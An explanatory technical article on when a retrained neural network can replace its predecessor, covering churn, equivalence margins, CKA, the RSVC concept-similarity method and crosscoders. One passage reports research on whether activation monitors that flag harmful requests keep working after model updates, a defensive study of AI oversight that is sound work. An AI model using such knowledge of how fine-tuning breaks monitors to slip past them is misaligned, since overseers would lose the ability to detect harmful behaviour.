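# Using Concept-Based Similarity to Judge Whether Retrained Neural Networks Are Functionally Equivalent

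## What would make two retrained networks interchangeable?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Developers usually retrain a network for the same task when new data arrive, someone corrects the old data, or a better starting point becomes available. The retrained network almost never has exactly the same weights as its predecessor, so the people who rely on the old network have to decide whether the new one can replace it. They ordinarily compare the two networks' outputs. Another proposal is to extract the concepts each network has learned (patterns in its internal numbers that respond to recognisable groups of inputs) and measure how closely they match.

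Suppose an eye clinic screens diabetic patients with a network that classifies photographs of the retina. The supplier retrains the network and reports the same accuracy on the same test photographs. This gives the clinic very little information about whether the new network makes the mistakes its doctors have learned to expect, whether a second program can still sort referrals by the network's scores, or whether the old and new networks would perform equally well on photographs from the cameras the clinic will buy next year.

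A network like the clinic's consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation. The final part of the network, the head, turns the last hidden layer's activation into an output, which here is a score for each possible diagnosis. The diagnosis with the highest score is the prediction.

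Training starts from some initial weights, often random, and adjusts them a little after each small batch of examples. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Developers can also pretrain a network on a large general collection and then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training on the data that matter to them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined a retinal network that was pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and then fine-tuned on retinal images from the United States and India.

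A retrained model can differ from the old one in seed, data or pretrained weights. Even if all of these are fixed, retraining may not reproduce the old model. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) repeated training with identical initial weights and data order. Training on CPUs produced identical networks, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps because the hardware is not fully deterministic.

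### Four meanings of "equivalent"

The weakest claim of interchangeability is that two networks have equal average accuracy, meaning they get the same share of a test set right. That is enough for a researcher ranking training methods on a benchmark, or for a firm that gains the same amount from every correct answer. The comparison is easy because it reduces each network to one number, but that number leaves out which inputs the network gets right. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show five networks from separate training runs, all about 76% accurate on ImageNet, whose predictions for individual pictures vary widely.

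People and programs that have adapted to the old network need the new one to make the same prediction on each input. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

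Bansal and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so workers could earn more by learning where the system failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, the teams of workers and AI did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate system. The task was artificial, and the errors followed a simple rule, which a medical system's errors on real patients will not. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over, though the mechanism seems likely to.

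Such users mind some changes more than others. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that these flips can disrupt later processing steps even when average performance improves. Flips from wrong to right are welcome. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats flips between two wrong answers as benign, which is true only if all mistakes are equally bad. For the clinic, changing a severe case's label from "mild" to "healthy" makes the mistake worse.

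A third claim is that the networks behave the same on shifted inputs, which differ systematically from the training and test data. Anyone who will use the network in a new hospital, with new equipment or on a new population relies on this claim. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of the retinal network, varying only the random initial weights used in fine-tuning, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Their accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. The smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) was unlikely to explain the extra variation, according to a statistical check.

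Recent evidence from speech recognition is starker. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned one speech model with six seeds from the same starting weights. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed that had done best on the held-out recordings did worst. Six runs of one model are a small sample. A larger version of the model, run with three seeds, showed the same pattern more mildly, with a spread of 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 on Common Voice.

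The remaining claim is that the networks' internals are equally useful, which matters to people who use a network's activations instead of its output or alongside it. Some developers remove the head and train a new one on the same activations for another task. Others attach a monitor, often a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations and flags, say, a harmful request to a language model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, left such probes unchanged while updating the models beneath them. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, mostly left the probes working, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Realigning the activations, which required no labelled examples, repaired the failures that needed it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that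 probes that describe each activation by its relation to a shared set of reference texts withstood fine-tuning better than standard ones.

Two networks that make the same predictions on a test set have the same accuracy on that set, but little else is guaranteed. Even if their outputs match on every possible input, a tool built to read one network's internals may not work on the other. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged, but a monitor set up to read the first neuron now reads the wrong one.

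### An input set and a margin

Replacement in the ordinary sense concerns outputs, and for outputs there are exact definitions. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define two networks $f$ and $f'$ as strictly equivalent if

$$f(x) = f'(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in I,$$

where $I$ is the set of allowed inputs. Almost no retrained model will pass. Part of the trouble is the set. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers an owner who wants to replace one image classifier with another, and points out that agreement on every possible image is far too much to ask, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. It suggests a chosen set of real images together with slightly brighter and darker variants of them.

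The other part is the demand for exact equality. Eleftheriadis and colleagues relax it with a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert f(x) - f'(x) \rVert_p < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in I.$$

The bars stand for a distance between the two lists of output scores, and $p$ selects the kind of distance. Suppose the old network gives three classes the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for one input, and the new one gives (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The largest change in any score is 0.1, and the changes add up to 0.2. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the pair passes if the distance is the largest change and fails if it is the sum. Both networks predict the second class, so an owner who uses only the predicted class would see no difference.

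If model B is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of A, and C is within $\varepsilon$ of B, C may still be almost $2\varepsilon$ away from A. If an owner retrains every year and compares each network only with the previous one, the networks can therefore drift far from the original even though every comparison passes. It is safer to compare each new network with the one that users know.

Proving either property for all inputs in a set is hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving agreement within $\varepsilon$ is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple type of unit. No known algorithm solves coNP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. In practice, owners run both networks on a finite sample and count the inputs on which the property fails.

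The usual count is churn, the share of inputs on which the old and the new model give different predictions. For a sample $S$ of $N$ inputs,

$$C(f, f'; S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}'_i\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ are the classes that the two networks predict for input $i$, and the bracketed term counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ limits how far any single output may move. Churn measures how many predictions change, and takes no notice of how far the scores moved: a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 can flip a prediction between two classes, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves it alone. The program that sorts the clinic's referrals by score would feel the second change and not the first, so its owner should compare the scores as well.

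Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs on a stated set of inputs differ by no more than a stated margin, so that one can replace the other. The term has no definite meaning unless both the set and the margin are specified. The equivalence margin is the largest difference the user has decided in advance to tolerate, for instance a churn of 2% on photographs from the clinic's present cameras.

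Graded definitions can also be too loose. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, call strict equivalence "of limited interest" and count two functions as similar when their outputs correlate above a threshold. By that standard, two functions are very similar even if one always outputs double the other. This suits their purpose, which includes detecting stolen models, but it would not suit a clinic that refers every patient with a score above 0.5, because doubling the scores could change which patients are referred.

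### Two models, each 90% accurate

Two equally accurate models can still disagree on many items. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 items and each gets 900 right. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 100 items, they never disagree. If their errors do not overlap, each model is wrong on 100 items that the other gets right, and they disagree on 200. This is the maximum, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove the general rule that churn, the fraction of items on which two models disagree, never exceeds the sum of their error rates.

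Between these extremes, the number of disagreements depends on how many errors the two models share. If both are wrong on $k$ items, each has $100 - k$ errors of its own, so with two classes they disagree on $200 - 2k$ items. With more classes, they can also give different wrong answers on the $k$ shared errors, so the total lies between $200 - 2k$ and $200 - k$. If their errors were independent, the models would share about 10 and, with two classes, disagree on about 180 items. To keep disagreement within 5%, or 50 items, two-class models would have to share at least 75 of their 100 errors.

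Because the accuracies are equal, $100 - k$ items flip from wrong to right and the same number flip from right to wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) expresses the right-to-wrong flips as a negative flip rate, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one gets wrong. In the example, this rate can reach 100 out of 900, or about 11%, with no change in accuracy.

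Replacing a model with a slightly more accurate one can still change many predictions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that when a 91% accurate model replaces a 90% accurate one, churn, the share of predictions that change, can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Real retrained models fall well inside such limits, but an owner can't tell where from accuracy alone.

### Outputs and internals

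The last two subsections concern only functional similarity. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, discusses it alongside representational similarity. Both kinds of measure compare two networks on the same $N$ inputs. Functional measures compare the networks' outputs, which for $C$ classes form a table of $N$ rows and $C$ columns for each network. Representational measures compare internal activations, so the tables have one column for each of the $D$ neurons in a chosen layer.

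One can compare two output tables entry by entry, because each column stands for the same class in both networks. In an activation table, the order of the columns is arbitrary, so the counterpart of column 3 may be column 57 in the other network, or be spread over many columns. Anyone defining a representational measure therefore has to choose which transformations of the activations count as no difference, such as reordering the neurons and perhaps also rotating or rescaling the whole space. That choice affects the score, and Klabunde and colleagues find little research to guide it. Measures that compare learned concepts are also representational, so they require the same choice.

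Outputs are much easier to compare than activations, but one reason to compare activations as well is that test inputs are finite. High agreement may only reflect easy inputs, as Klabunde and colleagues warn. For example, two of the retinal networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues gave probabilities that matched the true frequencies of disease almost equally well on the four camera types in the training data, but the networks behaved quite differently on a fifth type. An owner without photographs from the fifth type could not have learned this from outputs. Comparing activations might have given a warning, although activations also depend on which inputs are chosen. They do provide more information about each input, often hundreds of numbers instead of one label.

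A second reason is that differences need explaining. A churn of 3% means that 3% of predictions changed, but it doesn't show why. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. If the old version of such a network has a concept that responds to ink and the retrained version doesn't, the loss of that concept could explain the churn and give the owner a reason to welcome it.

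When a user wants to reuse a monitor that reads a network's internals, comparing the networks' outputs does not test whether the monitor will still work. A similarity score does not replace trying the monitor on the new model either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful prompts trained on four base models, applied them to two successors of each, and concluded that a measured change in the internals does not by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) transferred probes between 30 pairs of language models by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. More flexible maps aligned the activations more closely but did not improve probe transfer.

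## How is similarity measured through learned concepts?

Most representational measures reduce the activations of two networks to a single number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed one of the most widely used, centered kernel alignment (CKA), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Because only the rows of the two activation tables correspond, one for each input, CKA first computes how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs. It then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. The score goes up if, for example, the clinic's old and new networks both give photographs 12 and 40 similar activations and photographs 12 and 77 very different ones.

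Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two activation tables, after subtracting each column's mean. The usual version, linear CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each layer had only one neuron, it would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons. Reordering the neurons, rotating the activation space or multiplying all activations by one constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others alters it. Kornblith and colleagues kept that sensitivity on purpose. They proved that a measure which ignores every invertible linear transformation can no longer tell networks apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

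CKA doesn't identify what differs between two networks. Suppose the old network's layer contains ten concepts, equally strong and uncorrelated with each other, and the new network has kept nine and lost the tenth. Linear CKA is then $\sqrt{9/10}$, or about 0.95, whether the lost concept responded to small haemorrhages or to the camera's date stamp. A network that kept all ten concepts but added a little independent noise to each, so that each correlated at about 0.974 with its old version, would also score 0.95. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, that such measures give a coarse view of the overlap and do not identify which features the networks share.

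The score can also overstate similarity. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between random, unrelated activations with 8,192 dimensions and 200 inputs. With so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each input resembles only itself in both sets of activations, and this shared pattern raises the score. Correcting for this bias lowered the score to 0.001.

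CKA can also err in the other direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that if two sets of activations are identical, moving a single point far enough away in one of them makes linear CKA collapse, even though all the other points still coincide. The next layer can ignore this shift if its weights are at right angles to it. They also adjusted networks to raise or lower CKA without much change in behaviour. CKA also depends on the choice of inputs, as churn does, because a score from a finite sample generally holds only for that sample (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026).

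### Cutting images into patches and activations into concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that scores each concept separately and provides pictures that a person can use to try to identify the concept. RSVC works on one class at a time, such as blue jays. It collects the images that a network classifies as blue jays, including those it misclassifies, so that the concepts also cover the network's mistakes.

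A photograph usually shows several things at once, so RSVC cuts each one into 16 evenly spaced patches, which are more likely to contain a single feature such as a tail or a piece of sky. It enlarges every patch to the network's normal input size and runs it through the network. The networks in the study had all trained on randomly cropped images, so the patches are similar to their training inputs.

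The outcome is an activation table $A$ with one row for each of $n$ patches and one column for each of $d$ neurons. RSVC approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx UW.$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $W$ is a concept, a direction in the layer's activation space. Each row of $U$ holds the concept coefficients of one patch. In a layer of three neurons, let one concept be $(2,0,1)$ and another $(0,3,1)$. A patch with coefficients 2 and 1 then has the activation

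$$2\cdot(2,0,1)+1\cdot(0,3,1)=(4,3,3).$$

The factorisation starts from the activations alone and searches for the $U$ and $W$ whose product comes closest to them.

RSVC allows no negative numbers in $U$, so a concept is either absent from a patch or present to some degree. The study used two families of network, and RSVC constrains $W$ differently for each. ResNets are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Their activations at the chosen layer are never negative, so RSVC allows no negative numbers in $W$ either (non-negative matrix factorisation). Vision transformers (ViTs) divide the image into tiles and exchange information between them. Their activations can be positive or negative, so RSVC allows both in $W$ (semi-non-negative matrix factorisation).

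The researchers chose $k=10$ concepts per class to balance the accuracy of the approximation against the computation it requires. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this gives 10,000 concepts per network.

The two networks have separate factorisations, so concept 3 in one has no special relation to concept 3 in the other. They also start from different patches, since the networks don't classify exactly the same images as blue jays. RSVC pools the two collections and runs all the patches through both networks. It then leaves each network's concepts as they are and recomputes only the coefficients. For network 1,

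$$U_1=\arg\min_{U\ge 0}\lVert A_1-UW_1\rVert^2,$$

which means choosing the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the activations. Both networks now have coefficients for the same patches.

### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

If both networks have learned to recognise a blue jay's tail, patches with tails should stand out in both. RSVC tests this by trying to predict network 1's concept coefficients from network 2's activations. It looks for a table of weights $B$ that minimises

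$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2B-U_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert_1,$$

and the predicted coefficients are $\hat U_{2\to1}=A_2B$. The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is the lasso penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which forces most weights to zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value in the study, the prediction of each concept rests on relatively few neurons.

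Without a restraint like this, the test would be too easy to pass. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, one of the networks in the study, has 2,048 neurons, and for some classes the fit may use as few as 80 patches. With more neurons than patches, a regression can usually reproduce any coefficients, including those of a concept that network 2 has never learned. A closely related problem led Kornblith and colleagues to reject measures that are unaffected by any linear transformation. As a further safeguard, RSVC fits five regressions on different parts of the training images, averages their weights, and computes the final score on validation or test images.

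The score for concept $j$ is the correlation between its predicted and real coefficients:

$$s_j=\operatorname{corr}\left(\hat U_{2\to1}[:,j],\;U_1[:,j]\right).$$

It lies between −1 and 1 and is the "concept similarity" in RSVC. The researchers also tried rank correlation, which uses only the order of the coefficients, and found very similar results.

The result depends on which network is treated as network 1. If it is the old network, a low score marks a concept that the old network represented and the new one apparently does not. Swapping the networks finds concepts that the new one has gained. CKA gives the same value in either order, so it can't distinguish a loss from a gain.

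A network's own activations do not predict its coefficients perfectly, because the factorisation is approximate and the regression is restricted. RSVC therefore computes a same-model baseline by predicting $U_1$ from $A_1$. A similarity of 0.60 suggests that network 2 lacks something if the baseline is 0.95, but it is very little evidence about network 2 if the baseline is 0.62, since the concept is then nearly as hard to recover from network 1 itself. Kondapaneni and colleagues found baselines well above the scores between different networks, which means the prediction task is feasible, though some important concepts in the vision transformers had low baselines.

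A high score means that a weighted sum of network 2's activations can reproduce the concept, even if network 2 has no single matching concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), which compares other kinds of concept dictionary, also notes that good prediction by regression does not imply a one-to-one match. For example, ResNet-50 had a concept for volleyball players in action, with an emphasis on hands and arms near the net. RSVC's regression predicted this concept from the smaller ResNet-18 using separate neurons that responded to balls in the air, athletes in indoor gyms and close-ups of nets. The prediction was only partly successful, but with slightly more suitable neurons it could have scored well even if ResNet-18 had no single feature for players in action.

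### A cheaper score that usually comes out lower

It would be simpler to skip the regression and correlate the two sets of coefficients directly. RSVC offers this as a quick alternative. For every pair of concepts it computes

$$R_{ij}=\operatorname{corr}\left(U_1[:,i],\;U_2[:,j]\right),$$

and concept $i$ of network 1 receives the highest correlation in its row, $\max_j R_{ij}$.

This maximum-correlation score tends to be too low because the two factorisations can divide the same information differently. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of a dog's ears and snout, which one factorisation may combine in a single concept and the other may separate. If the ear and snout coefficients in network 2 are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and network 1's combined coefficient is their sum, then the combined concept correlates with each part at $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.71. A regression that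 can add the two parts would reach 1, apart from the effect of the penalty. With three such parts, the best single match would be only 0.58.

Ten concepts also do not capture everything in a layer, so a feature that network 2 represents may be in the part its factorisation left out. The regression can still find that feature because it uses the full activations. In a direct comparison on four pairs of networks, the regression score was higher for most concepts, and the two scores rose and fell together. The researchers therefore describe the maximum correlation as a noisy lower bound. The bound is not guaranteed, because some concepts scored higher on maximum correlation than on regression, and the highest of ten correlations will sometimes be high by chance.

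The maximum correlation is faster to compute than the regression. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the regression took two and a half hours on one graphics card for the last layer alone, while the maximum correlation took four hours for every combination of 17 layers in one network and 49 in the other. In these layer-by-layer comparisons, similarity was highest in early layers, fell gradually with depth and rose slightly near the end. An owner who compares two networks at an early layer is therefore likely to overestimate how similar they are overall.

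Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, compared three object detectors by matching separately extracted concepts according to where in the image each was active. They turned each concept into a mask over the image and divided the area two masks shared by the total area they covered. Two masks of 40 and 50 pixels with 30 in common would score 30/60, or 0.5. This method accounts for location, which RSVC does only through its patches, but it would score two different concepts as similar if they occupied the same place.

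Vielhaben et al. (2025), in *Beyond Scalars*, question the idea that a concept is a straight direction. They describe each input by its closeness to curved surfaces in activation space and compare the resulting groupings. Their definition did better than linear ones in a sanity check. RSVC's factorisation and regression are both linear, so a feature encoded in a curved form could receive a low score even if both networks have it.

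### Five patches

Predicted coefficients can correlate highly with the real ones and still be wrong on some patches. For example, a concept's real coefficients on five patches might be (4, 3, 1, 0, 0), while those predicted from the other network's activations are (3, 3, 1, 1, 0).

| Patch | Real coefficient | Predicted coefficient | Real above 3.5? | Predicted above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | yes | no |
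| 2 | 3 | 3 | no | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Both lists have the mean 1.6. Subtracting it, multiplying the two deviations for each patch and adding up gives 9.2. The squared deviations add up to 13.2 for the real coefficients and 7.2 for the predicted ones, so the correlation is

$$\frac{9.2}{\sqrt{13.2\times7.2}}\approx0.94.$$

Suppose the network's decision depends on whether this coefficient exceeds 3.5. The decision then changes for patch 1, one of the five patches, even though most people would call the similarity excellent. With a threshold of 2, no decisions change. The effect of the errors depends on whether they fall near the threshold, which a correlation does not measure.

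Correlation also ignores scale. If the predictions were (6, 6, 2, 2, 0), the correlation would still be 0.94, but patch 1 would now be on the correct side of the 3.5 threshold and patch 2 on the wrong side. This weakness makes correlated outputs too loose a standard for the clinic, and it applies to concepts as well. A real head combines many coefficients instead of applying a threshold to one, so a single error may do less harm than in this example, or several small errors may add up.

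### How much a concept contributes to the output

An error in a concept's coefficient has no effect if the head doesn't use that concept. RSVC therefore measures concept importance with a method called concept integrated gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one coefficient changes slightly. The method raises all of a patch's coefficients together, in proportion, from zero to their actual values, and averages the gradient for each coefficient along the way.

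Write $u$ for the patch's coefficients, and $h$ for the head's output for the class. The importance of concept $i$ for that patch is

$$\phi_i(u)=u_i\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial h(vW)}{\partial v_i}\right|_{v=\alpha u}d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average gradient between zero ($\alpha=0$) and the actual coefficients ($\alpha=1$), which the study approximated in 30 steps.

Averaging is necessary because the gradient at the end point alone can be misleading. For example, an output might rise one-for-one with a coefficient until the coefficient reaches 1, then stay level. At a coefficient of 4 the gradient is zero, as though the concept were irrelevant. But between 0 and 4 the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/4. Multiplying this by 4 gives 1, the amount the concept added to the output. In general, the concepts' contributions add up to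 the difference between the head's output for the rebuilt activation $uW$ and its output for an activation of zero.

Importance is calculated from the rebuilt activation, so it covers only what the ten concepts capture. Anything in the layer that the factorisation missed gets no importance, even if the head relies on it. Importance is also specific to the network that the concept came from. When network 2 predicts a concept of network 1 very well, network 2 contains that information, but its own head may make little use of it. Computing importance took more than eleven of the roughly twenty hours needed for the ResNet comparison.

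An owner can use each concept's similarity and importance to sort the differences between the two networks. A concept with low similarity and low importance is specific to one network but contributes little to its decisions. A concept with low similarity and high importance deserves attention, because the old network relied on it and the new one may not represent it.

### Looking at what differs

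Researchers usually display a concept by showing the images with the largest coefficients. This can hide differences between two networks, which may have the same ten strongest examples but unrelated coefficients for all other images. The regression makes a match on the strongest examples more likely, because squared error penalizes mistakes on the largest coefficients most.

RSVC adds two more displays, one of the patches whose coefficients the regression overestimated most and one of the patches whose coefficients it underestimated most. In the five-patch example, patch 4 would be in the first and patch 1 in the second. A person then tries to judge what the patches in each display have in common. For some concepts in the study, the researchers could not name any pattern.

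Extracting concepts separately from each network may be a poor starting point when the two networks are very similar. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, trained a tiny network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version (94% accurate) with the final one (98%). Non-negative factorisation found nearly the same concepts in both, and the displays of images with the highest coefficients for each concept were practically identical. The two versions differed in the smaller, noisier coefficients of digits that the early version was unsure about.

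Their newer method, RDX, looks directly for differences between the networks. It ranks the distances between inputs in each network and picks out groups of inputs that are close together in one and far apart in the other. In the digit experiment, RDX found particular styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the early version mixed up. According to the RDX paper, such differences do not always match differences in classification, so RDX gives an owner better candidates to investigate but does not determine whether one network can replace the other. The results cast doubt on concept displays in general, but less on RSVC's scores, because those use every coefficient and not just the largest.

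### Planting a difference

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether RSVC could detect a difference they had deliberately created between two networks. They trained two copies of ResNet-18 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, after adding a small pink square at random places in some of the images. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a species of sea duck, so it helped identify them. In the second network's data, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help identify any of them. The first network should therefore have learned to rely on the square and the second to ignore it. Both were about 34% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

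The researchers then put the square on every test photograph of an eider and ran RSVC. Cutting the photographs into patches was essential because only some patches of each bird contained the square, which let the method separate the square from the duck. One of the first network's concepts clearly responded to pink squares. The similarity between that concept's coefficients and those predicted from the second network's activations was about 0. The patches with overestimated coefficients showed that the regression could not distinguish the square from ordinary background.

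RSVC gave very high similarity scores to two other eider concepts, one for the bird's black and white pattern and one for water in the background. Of the three concepts that the researchers displayed, only the planted one scored low.

This is a good basic check, and it resembles a real situation, since the pink square played much the same role as the surgical ink in the skin-lesion classifier that D'Amour and colleagues described. But it was also an easy test, because the square was vivid and unlike anything in a natural photograph, and the researchers knew which class to examine. A test on one pair of networks can't show how often RSVC would miss a subtler difference or report one that isn't there.

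### Four pairs of different networks

The main experiments compared four pairs of networks that no one would expect to be interchangeable. Three pairs were trained on ImageNet and differed in size or family. The fourth pair was two vision transformers of the same size, one pretrained with DINO and the other with MAE, and both then fine-tuned on NABirds. Neither pretraining method uses labels: DINO trains a network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE trains it to fill in hidden parts of images.

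| Pair | Main difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | size | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | family | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | size | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| DINO and MAE | pretraining method | 71.2% and 71.2% |

In the layer just before the head, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. This is fairly modest, since a correlation of 0.6 means that the predicted coefficients account for only $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the variation in the real ones. The 0.6 figure is read from where the points in a plot are densest, so it doesn't give the exact share of concepts above that level. DINO and MAE were more similar, averaging 0.80 in both directions.

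These scores provide a reference level. If networks of different families already reach 0.6 on most concepts, a retrained model that scores 0.6 against its predecessor is no more similar to it, by this measure, than a network of another design might be. The same paper also reports experiments that retrained a single ResNet-18 design with changes to the seed, data and pretraining. Larger changes in training produced more dissimilar concepts.

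Most of the concepts with very low similarity in the ResNets also had low importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to the combined effects of concepts with medium similarity and medium importance, and they support this with a test that substitutes predicted coefficients for real ones. A model's owner could easily describe a single missing concept and perhaps repair it, but would have no obvious place to start with many slightly altered ones.

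However, every pair except DINO and MAE had a few concepts that were very important to one network but that the other predicted poorly. For example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression from ViT-S gave too much weight to pictures of weight plates and too little to pictures of people, so ViT-S seems to represent the equipment but not the act of lifting it. ViT-S had a concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries, and ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce it at all.

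The researchers warn against treating such gaps as faults, since there are many correct ways to recognise a strawberry. ResNet-50 may do so perfectly well without a concept for mixed fruit, and testing this requires checking its predictions on pictures of fruit.

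## Do methods that learn a shared set of concepts measure the same thing?

RSVC extracts each network's concepts separately and matches them afterwards. Several other methods learn one numbered list of concepts for both networks, so that concept 12, for example, should mean the same thing in each. These methods' scores are not interchangeable, because some measure how well one network's concepts can reconstruct the other's activations, while others measure whether a given concept responds to the same inputs in both networks. The same pair of networks can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

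### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of these methods build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose weights they leave alone. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of concept coefficients, nearly all of them zero. This list is the input's code. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code. In the version that Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, use, the code $z$ and the rebuilt activation $\hat x$ are

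$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=\sum_k z_k d_k.$$

The concepts $d_k$ form the dictionary. TopK keeps the $K$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the dictionary to bring $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$.

RSVC extracts ten concepts per class, whereas an SAE has one dictionary for all inputs. The dictionary usually has more concepts than the layer has neurons, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three concepts, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The activation $(3,4)$ is 3 times the first concept plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If $K=1$, only the second description is allowed. The codes $(3,4,0)$ and $(0,0,5)$ reconstruct the same activation, which is a problem when two networks share a dictionary.

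Separate SAEs for the old and new networks would number their concepts independently, as RSVC's factorisations do. Even two SAEs trained on the same network can find different concepts.

### Two ways to share a dictionary

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which gives both networks the same code. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the old and new networks' activations for one input, the code is

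$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_1x_1+W_2x_2+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders rebuild $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $z$, so each concept has one coefficient but two directions, one per network. Training penalises the errors of both decoders and also penalises each coefficient in proportion to the lengths of the concept's two directions. A direction that doesn't help to rebuild a network's activations therefore shrinks towards zero. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the ratio

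$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

to sort the concepts. A value near 0.5 indicates a shared concept, near 1 one that only the old network has, and near 0 one that only the new network has.

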